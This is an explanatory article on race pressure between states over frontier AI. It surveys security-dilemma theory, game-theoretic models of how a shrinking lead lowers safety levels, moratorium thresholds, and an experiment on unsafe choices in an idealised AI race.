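# Race pressure between states: how one nation's AI program changes its rivals' choices, and who answers for the result

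## What does it mean for one country's AI program to put pressure on another?

Race pressure between states is the change in one government's incentives caused by another country's artificial intelligence program. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the programs that build them. In late 2026 the United States and China lead the field, and most writing on race pressure is about them, but the idea applies to any pair of rivals. When one country pulls ahead, officials in the other may decide to move faster, accept more risk, or take AI out of ordinary politics and treat it as a security matter. Scholars of international relations studied such reactions for decades before AI came along, mostly in relation to armies, navies and nuclear weapons, and the debate over AI borrows much of its vocabulary from their work.

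Here, the *first state* is the country whose AI program is under discussion, and the *responding state* is the country that reacts to it. The same country can be both, and usually is in a long rivalry.

### How the pressure travels

Race pressure from one country's AI program takes effect only through a decision by another country's government. Suppose that country A trains a stronger model, country B's government responds by cutting the testing period for its own models from six months to one, and one of B's models then helps somebody build a weapon. B's program harmed the victims, and A's contribution, if it made one, was to give B's officials a reason to cut testing. AI programs can also affect foreigners without any such decision. A badly controlled system could cause an accident whose damage crosses a border, a government could use AI to attack a foreign power grid, or cheap AI services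 from abroad could put translators out of work.

This makes the effect hard to measure. To show that A's program caused the shorter tests, one needs to know what B's government would have done had A held back. Perhaps B's companies had wanted shorter tests all along and A gave them an excuse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats, and they see a resemblance to these cases in the technology industry's lobbying today. A change in conduct is therefore evidence of race pressure, but not proof. Pressure can also exist without a change in conduct, since officials may feel it strongly and resist it.

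A government that yields to this pressure can respond in three ways. It can speed up, with more money, more computing power or fewer delays. It can cut its safety margin, which is the time, testing, safeguards and restraint that a developer or government keeps beyond the minimum needed to deploy a system. Or it can securitize AI, treating it as a matter of national security that justifies secrecy, state control and exceptional measures. Rendall and colleagues expect these responses to occur together, because a race would draw time and money away from safety research and secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. But they need not occur together, since a government that securitizes its laboratories may well slow them down as foreign researchers lose access and results stop circulating.

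The first state exerts pressure through what it builds, what it denies to others and what its people say about winning. A stronger model or a larger data center changes what the rival must plan for, whatever its owners intended. Denial works mainly through export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI, they cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) describes a loop in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. This mechanism is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in presenting the restrictions as self-defeating, and it offers no measurements.

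The third channel is talk. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive work. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival learns from statements like these what it stands to lose. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, because stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. He adds that the US government has fairly little influence on those beliefs compared with companies and individuals who attract investment by promising as much as possible. Some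 of the pressure that one state puts on another therefore comes from people it does not control.

### The security dilemma

None of this requires ill will on either side. The classic explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, the cycle continues. Herz thought the pattern was as old as history and saw the atomic standoff of his day as its extreme form.

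In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) developed this into something closer to a theory. He observed that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states rarely have defenses that threaten only attackers. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast, cut its trade or isolate its colonies. Britain's intentions hardly changed that threat. Other countries also knew that a government that means no harm today cannot bind its successors.

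The reasoning behind a British railway proposal from 1903 could also apply to data centers. W. G. Nicholson set out the case to Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence for a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, but he did not mention the fourth possibility, that neither country would.

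In Jervis's account, governments are pushed hardest by the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive that mistake can wait and see, but one that might not survive it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. When American officials debated a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The equivalent fear in AI is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. People who expect such a lead to go to the first country that reaches superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) will feel race pressure acutely, while people who don't expect this have much less reason to feel it.

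### Attack, defence and where AI falls

The dilemma is sharper at some times than at others, and Jervis explained the difference with two variables.

One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He split this into two questions, one about money and one about timing. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar that the rival spends on forces for attack. If it takes less, arms races tend to settle down, because each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it. The second is whether striking first gives an advantage with the forces that both sides already have. If it does, a crisis can turn into a war that nobody planned.

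The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening its neighbours, and others can recognize an aggressor by the weapons it buys. Jervis thought this variable was the more powerful of the two, because an advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between defensive and offensive weapons nearly abolishes it. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

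| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma operates, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

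Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and it is used throughout both sectors. Algorithms that optimize a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. To check which use a laboratory was working on, inspectors would have to examine its code, training data and deployment patterns, which would reveal industrial and military secrets that the host wants to protect. Sarah Kreps similarly argues that rivals could count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to count because it lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Outsiders can still track computing hardware and energy use, and Vaynman and Volpe think governments could create the missing distinction through policy, by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware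 or follow distinct safety protocols.

Kreps argues from this opacity that if ambiguity frightens states, a fast and reasonably transparent move to AGI would be safer than a long, murky one. Jervis gives reason to doubt this. He wrote that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side would not turn aggressive later. Transparency would be valuable because it would relieve the immediate worry and give warning of trouble, but it would not remove a rival's lead.

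Whether AI favors attack or defence is much less clear. The opinions that Rendall and colleagues collect diverge widely. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. Others think that espionage would make any lead short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect shield against nuclear attack, because nobody could test such a system under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, randomize its movements and disconnect its networks. If he is right, race pressure between nuclear powers could be much weaker. Jervis held that secure nuclear forces have the same effect as a strong defence, because each side can ignore most of what the other builds. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would then lose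 money and influence but remain safe from conquest. But Fearon's argument covers only nuclear war, and a government may also fear economic dependence or subversion.

This puts AI in the top row of the table, but nobody yet knows whether attack or defense has the advantage, so its column is uncertain. Governments will not wait to find out, and they have been wrong before. European leaders in 1914 believed that attack had the advantage, armed and mobilized accordingly, and learned in the trenches that defense did.

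### When firmness provokes and when restraint invites trouble

When a rival is catching up, a state has to decide whether to press harder or hold back. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a 2017 course on American foreign policy, sets out two answers that go back to an earlier book by Jervis. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, believing this will improve its behavior. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first decides that it was too mild and adds more punishment, until two countries with minor differences become enemies. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. The other state sees them as weakness, demands more, and then doesn't believe the warnings when the first state finally stands firm.

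Spirals grow when leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too, and so take any objection as proof of bad intent. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, telling a Senate hearing in 1949 that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. It apparently did not occur to Acheson that the Soviet Union might be afraid. Jervis was just as clear about the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to look for insecurity behind a neighbor's threats, and they treated Hitler as if he were acting out of insecurity.

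Both the spiral model and the deterrence model appear in arguments about AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a spiral when they warn that Washington could goad Beijing into a contest it has not yet joined. The deterrence model underlies the familiar reply that if one country slows down, the other will take the lead.

According to the handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, which model fits depends on whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether what it wants is cumulative, meaning that getting some makes it easier to take more. Advanced chips seem cumulative, since they are used to train better systems, which speed up further research. China is also strong. On those two counts, an American official has reason to be firm, and a Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States. The two governments are least likely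 to agree about each other's aims and the legitimacy of each other's claims.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the word "spiral" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and distinguish these from the tragic kind that comes from security competition itself. The difference matters because better information should reduce race pressure that rests on a misunderstanding, but could make things worse if a rival's lead really would be dangerous.

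### Racing and competing

To call AI competition between countries a "race" is already to take a side in the argument. A race, strictly speaking, has a shared finish line, and whoever reaches it first takes a prize that the others can no longer win. Ordinary competition has no such point. Two countries can compete for decades in cars or electrical equipment, swap the lead several times and both end up richer. A country that falls a month behind in that kind of competition loses a month's sales. With a finish line in view, the same delay might lose it the whole prize, and a month of testing starts to look too risky.

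Whether the AI race has a finish line depends on the old question of whether the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who believe that the first superintelligence will settle the balance of power think there is a finish line. Vaynman and Volpe disagree. They compare AGI to electricity, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, and doubt that a brief lead would be worth much. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues did not impose a single definition of "race" on their contributors, and they cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. A race also needs a finish line that both sides share. If American laboratories are pursuing superintelligence while the Chinese government mainly wants AI in its factories, only the Americans are racing, and Rendall and colleagues are among those who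 doubt that China has started.

Calling AI competition a race can also make it one. Paraná points out that once each side assumes restraint only lets the other move ahead, acceleration appears rational to both. Race pressure does not require a real race. A government that wrongly believes there is a finish line will hurry just as much as if there were one, and even plain competition gives it some reason to hurry.

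Who is responsible for the consequences is a separate question, and people disagree about it. Some argue that the first state harms others, as a factory does when its smoke drifts across a border, because it sets off a foreseeable reaction whose risks fall on people who never agreed to them. Others argue that the responding government chose freely and must answer for the results itself.

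## When does a rival's progress make cutting safety the rational choice?

Game theorists have tried to state exactly when a rational government would cut safety because a rival is catching up. Their models leave out most of politics and keep only two or more players, a prize for finishing first, and a disaster that becomes more likely as the players take fewer precautions. The models can show which facts would have to hold for cutting safety to serve a state's own interest. They cannot predict what a particular government will do, and whether people behave this way in laboratory experiments is a separate question.

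### How a shrinking lead lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Its players are teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they can equally represent states. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Cutting safety by 0.1 therefore helps a team as much as having 0.1 more capability.

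The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one of them leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win the race, and its expected payoff would be just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the laggard can expect (1 − e)s. Undercutting stops being worthwhile at the point where

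s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to undercut it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula by a short verbal argument. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives both this formula and the laggard's choice, (1 − e)Δ/e, as a limiting case of a more general model.

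With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but that would be worth just under 0.1 to it, while staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it gains nothing by cutting. If the laggard then halves the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 0.4 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.8 |
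|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a leader has reason to cut safety whenever its lead is smaller than the enmity between the two sides. A rival's progress matters only because it narrows that lead, so if both sides improve by the same amount, the risk does not change.

The direction of the effect in the top row is more believable than its size. Disaster is certain in a dead heat because, in the model, the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and a team can trade safety for speed without limit. Real laboratories can't convert every precaution into speed, and luck plays some part in research.

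The race is also worse because disaster strikes everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a payoff of 0 for all competitors means the winner's failure hurts each of them equally, so a laggard that stays behind still bears the leader's risk. In other models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on players who skip precautions. If we changed Armstrong's model in the same way, a laggard that stays behind would get 1 − e even if the leader's system failed, and the break-even condition would become s − Δ = 1 − e. With e = 0.8 and a lead of Δ = 0.2, the leader could then sustain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25, because staying behind would no longer expose the laggard to disaster.

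### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy lowers the risk of disaster in much of their model, although in practice governments tend to fear the worst about what they cannot see. The model treats each team's capability as a random number between 0 and μ. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, its formulas give a disaster risk of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public.

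A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner will have taken big risks only if every team is weak, which is unlikely. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks if it sees another strong team close behind, and that happens more often. A team with no information about capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race, so it has less reason to make one.

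The result has limits. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, public information gives a risk of 67 percent and private information 78 percent, so openness helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who wrote their model for states and military technology, show that much depends on luck. They replaced the rule that the higher score always wins with a probability:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

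Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m measures how decisive a lead in k is. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m = 1 and 98 percent when m = 20. In the worked example, letting states see each other's positions increases the danger only when m exceeds about 6, where the same lead wins 77 percent of the time. Below that, it makes them safer, because a small cut in safety gains less against a close rival.

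Higher values of m usually mean more danger, whatever the states know. The paper suggests that m rises as a technology matures. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could be sure that extra effort would help. If frontier AI becomes more predictable, so that more computing power reliably produces a stronger system, race pressure should grow even if nobody's intentions change.

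If the state that loses the race also deploys its system, which seems likely with AI, both states' precautions affect the overall risk. Each state is then less careful, because part of the benefit of its care goes to its rival, and the danger increases with the loser's share of the risk.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped is more helpful than knowing how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who push a technology forward, at the risk of disaster, until each decides to stop for good. The paper is about firms but suggests that the model may also fit states. If each side sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because either side can stop there knowing that the other will see it and stop too. Racing until disaster can become self-enforcing if the news travels slowly enough, or if each side thinks it too likely that the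 other would never stop under any circumstances. Inspectors who could confirm a halt without measuring a rival's strength would therefore be especially useful.

### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, when capabilities are public, the laggard never wins and only limits how careful the leader can be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, gives the laggard a real chance of winning and lets both states wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it may move up a level. It can deploy the technology at the limit of its knowledge, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. At level 3 the technology is safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, and e is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

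The laggard deploys its cruder version at once, and takes the full risk, if its enmity (how much it minds losing) and its chance of winning are both high. It waits if its enmity is low or the cruder version is hopeless. More enmity can make up for weaker technology, but only up to a point, since a state with almost no chance of winning has almost nothing to gain by gambling.

Progress can make a lagging rival either more or less willing to cut safety. A laggard too weak to compete becomes more reckless as it gets within reach of the leader. But one that is already gambling becomes safer if it draws level, because it can then deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better. A tie is therefore not always the worst case. Stafford and colleagues compare the gambler to a runner who is just far enough behind that cutting a corner is the only way to win.

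They also found that better safety technology can raise the risk. In an example with e = 0.3, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge at every stage if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20 percent, neither deploys while one is behind, and if they draw level they choose the safer version. A discovery that cut the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to stop waiting, which would raise the overall chance of disaster. Safety improvements have this effect only near such a tipping point. Where enmity is so high that both states would deploy their most powerful systems anyway, making those systems safer reduces the danger.

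### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

People who think a race is unavoidable often argue that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the assumption behind this argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is its rival's.

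| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gains a state one point whatever its rival does, so both states race and end up with 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this unless somebody can enforce it.

Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that takes 10 points from each. This lowers both states' expected payoffs by 2 points in every cell except the one where both hold back.

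| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each state now does best to hold back if its rival does, but still does best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to settle for a hare if they doubt each other. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma, because both states would keep an agreement if each were confident that the other would.

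Suppose instead that one hurried program is safe enough, but two at once carry a 40 percent chance of the same disaster, perhaps because the rivals would provoke each other into a war. This changes only the cell where both states race.

| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | −2, −2 |

This is the game of chicken. A state does better to race if it expects its rival to give way, and to give way if it expects its rival to race. Each state therefore has a reason to convince its rival that it can't stop.

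More generally, let p be the chance of disaster if one state races, q the chance if both do, and D the harm to each. With these payoffs, racing gains a state 1 point whatever its rival does. The expected loss from racing is pD if the rival holds back, and (q − p)D if the rival is racing, because the rival's racing already creates a risk of p. If both losses are below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only pD is above 1, it is a stag hunt, and if only (q − p)D is above 1, it is chicken. If both are above 1, each state holds back whatever the other does. Which game the states are playing therefore depends on how bad the disaster would be and on how much of the risk the second racer adds.

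*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline program and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. It assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI and that both have the same beliefs about the risks and rewards. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable, so the race need not remain a prisoner's dilemma. The paper concludes that the incentives will favor speed until governments coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),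 adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and suggests that they could make cooperation possible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, meaning that a state that understood the risks would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected its rival to. The paper derives this from the case for racing itself, accepting for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, progress would have to come in a sudden jump, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But a rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.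 A system that could overpower the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden jump would leave them the least time to learn how to control it. Even if the winning state kept control, whoever commanded the system could escape the checks of a democracy.

The argument works against anyone who claims that winning would be both total and safe, but it is less complete as proof of a stag hunt. A stag hunt requires pD to be large, which takes a high probability of losing control as well as a terrible outcome, and the paper declines to estimate that probability. A government that thought loss of control very unlikely could accept everything the paper says about severity and still prefer to race alone. The paper also expects inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, although others, including Vaynman and Volpe, consider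 military and civilian AI almost impossible to separate.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that a disaster would hit every state. In the model, the race has already begun and the winner takes almost all of the prize. A state that waits still suffers if its rival's system fails, so the harm from a disaster counts equally against waiting and deploying and cancels out of the decision. A bigger disaster therefore makes the result worse without making any state more careful. Tan calls the range of conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the disaster grows.

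Tan's result corresponds to the right-hand column of the stag hunt table, where p and q are equal and racing beats holding back by one point however large D becomes. In the left-hand column D does not cancel out, because a state that holds back along with its rival avoids the disaster altogether. Tan acknowledges that he assumes by default that the opponent accelerates, while the RAND model describes the choice before the race starts. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing and trust. It matters both whether governments believe their rivals are already committed to racing and whether that belief is correct.

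### The price of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad losing control would have to be before two self-interested states would stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races with a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 and losing control is worth −C, where C can be far greater than 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0.

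In the paper's case of fairly predictable technology, two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance of eventually winning if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82 percent. The formulas then put the turning points for C at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, which is the stag hunt again. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races.

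These thresholds fall when the prize is smaller or less certain. If losing safely still brings 30 percent of the value of winning, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the technology is twice as unpredictable, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety then improves the odds less.

By this measure, a government that thought loss of control could mean extinction should need little persuading to stop racing. But the thresholds depend heavily on the 15 percent risk. A government that expected the same gain in speed for a 1.5 percent risk would keep racing against a paused rival until C reached about 25. Officials can therefore accept that a catastrophe would be terrible and still want to race, as long as they believe their own engineers can probably prevent it.

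The paper argues that governments' perception of C is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety summit and institutes that followed in 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but a government sacrifices very little by setting up a safety institute compared with giving up superintelligence. The paper makes a stronger case that a moratorium could be in a state's interest than that one is near.

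### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have argued that a large lead for the United States and its allies would buy time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also quote them on the military benefits, citing Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to secure military superiority. Amodei has since also called for slowing frontier AI development. The safety argument by itself implies that a government worried about accidents should try to pull further ahead.

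In Armstrong's model, a larger lead reduces risk as long as the rival's effort stays fixed. At e = 0.8, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 75 to 50 percent, and a lead of 0.8 removes it. The model also assumes that the leader spends its entire lead on safety. With a lead of 0.4, the leader gives up enough speed to bring the two scores level, and barely wins. A real government might prefer to keep some or all of its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that, under the usual case for racing, a country should avoid anything that slows its own frontier AI and should slow down its competitors. A government that fully followed this advice would never use its lead for safety.

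The moratorium model supports the argument more strongly because it lets the leader choose whether to pause. The table compares equal rivals with a case in which one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing. Both cases assume the same winner-takes-all prize and fairly predictable technology as before.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal rivals | One state leads by 0.2 |
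|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race: 15% risk | Both race: 15% risk |
| 2 | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% risk | Leader pauses, laggard races: 6% risk |
| 5 | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% risk | Both pause: 0% risk |
| 10 | Both pause: 0% risk | Both pause: 0% risk |

At C = 5, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. At C = 2, the laggard races while the leader pauses, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and creates the remaining risk. This outcome is better than a mutual race but worse than a mutual pause.

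Both models take the lead as given, so the rival cannot respond to it by building up its own capability or becoming more hostile. Suppose that a government tries to widen its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by denying its rival advanced chips, and that enmity, e, is 0.8. If the rival invests in a domestic industry and wins back half of that gain, the lead is only 0.3, and the risk in Armstrong's model falls from 75 percent to 62.5 percent instead of the 50 percent the government had hoped for. The policy may also increase enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while e grows from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Because safety is Δ/e, a policy helps only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. Export controls, or talk of permanent military superiority, could easily affect both the lead and the enmity.

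Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, follow the contest over time and let each side adjust its speed to the other's position. Their players are again firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, and AI can advance at any speed up to 1. Danger begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety. A player's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What the players do depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it would be to race forever:

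- Below (1 − g)(α − β), players that start level at the safe limit will not stay within it.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing can sustain itself, but so can mutual restraint.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, because a leader gains from a spell of caution even if its rival never slows.

In one of their examples, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The leader has a small advantage and can slow to the safe speed while its rival catches up. If both then stay at that speed, the risk disappears for good. But if the leader expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it and racing is worth 0.3448. That difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make a rational leader race. Whether the leader gives up its advantage for lasting safety therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. A leader may also refuse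 to wait if safety research is too far behind, since it would lose too much growth during a long pause. Restraint is harder to sustain if each side can hide its newest systems for a while, because a side that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other notices.

A rival that can't catch up may also try to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence carries a serious risk of war unless rivals fail to see what is at stake, the project stays secret, or rivals believe they can still win. But the argument for racing already assumes that rivals understand the stakes, and a project that needs enormous data centers would be hard to hide. A commanding lead would also take away a rival's hope of winning. In their account, then, a lead that gave engineers the most time to test a system would also give a nuclear-armed rival the strongest reason to sabotage or attack it.

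## Do people and states react this way in experiments and past arms races?

To test whether a close rival makes people careless, researchers have paid volunteers to race each other, asked officials and experts to role-play governments, and surveyed the public. Real arms races provide a longer record with higher stakes, but they have no control group.

### A race for two pounds

The most direct test put pairs of strangers in charge of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Of the participants whose choices the study analyzed, 44 percent were South African and 11 percent were Polish.

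In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's last move, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between one and five pence, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe.

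A player who won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60 percent version therefore had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback never hurt the other, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to many of the formal models.

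These rules make a small risk very profitable. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns £1.18. If one player instead chooses Unsafe in a single round, that player wins outright and can expect about £1.99, even under the 90 percent ceiling, because one round in nine adds only a 10 percent risk. But if both choose Unsafe throughout under that ceiling, each can expect about £0.14.

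The experiment's planned tests did not find the predicted effects. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both the 60 percent and 90 percent ceilings, although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance the prediction that players would be more careful under the 90 percent one. A separate gambling task, which measured each player's appetite for risk, also did not predict what they did in the race. Players did choose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later.

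The study's findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data and are more likely to find some by chance. The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. For a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move, that would mean about a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

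Some of this may not be imitation, since two bold players paired together will both choose Unsafe often without copying each other. Another analysis accounted for this by giving each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking. In that analysis, when a player's own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by only 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

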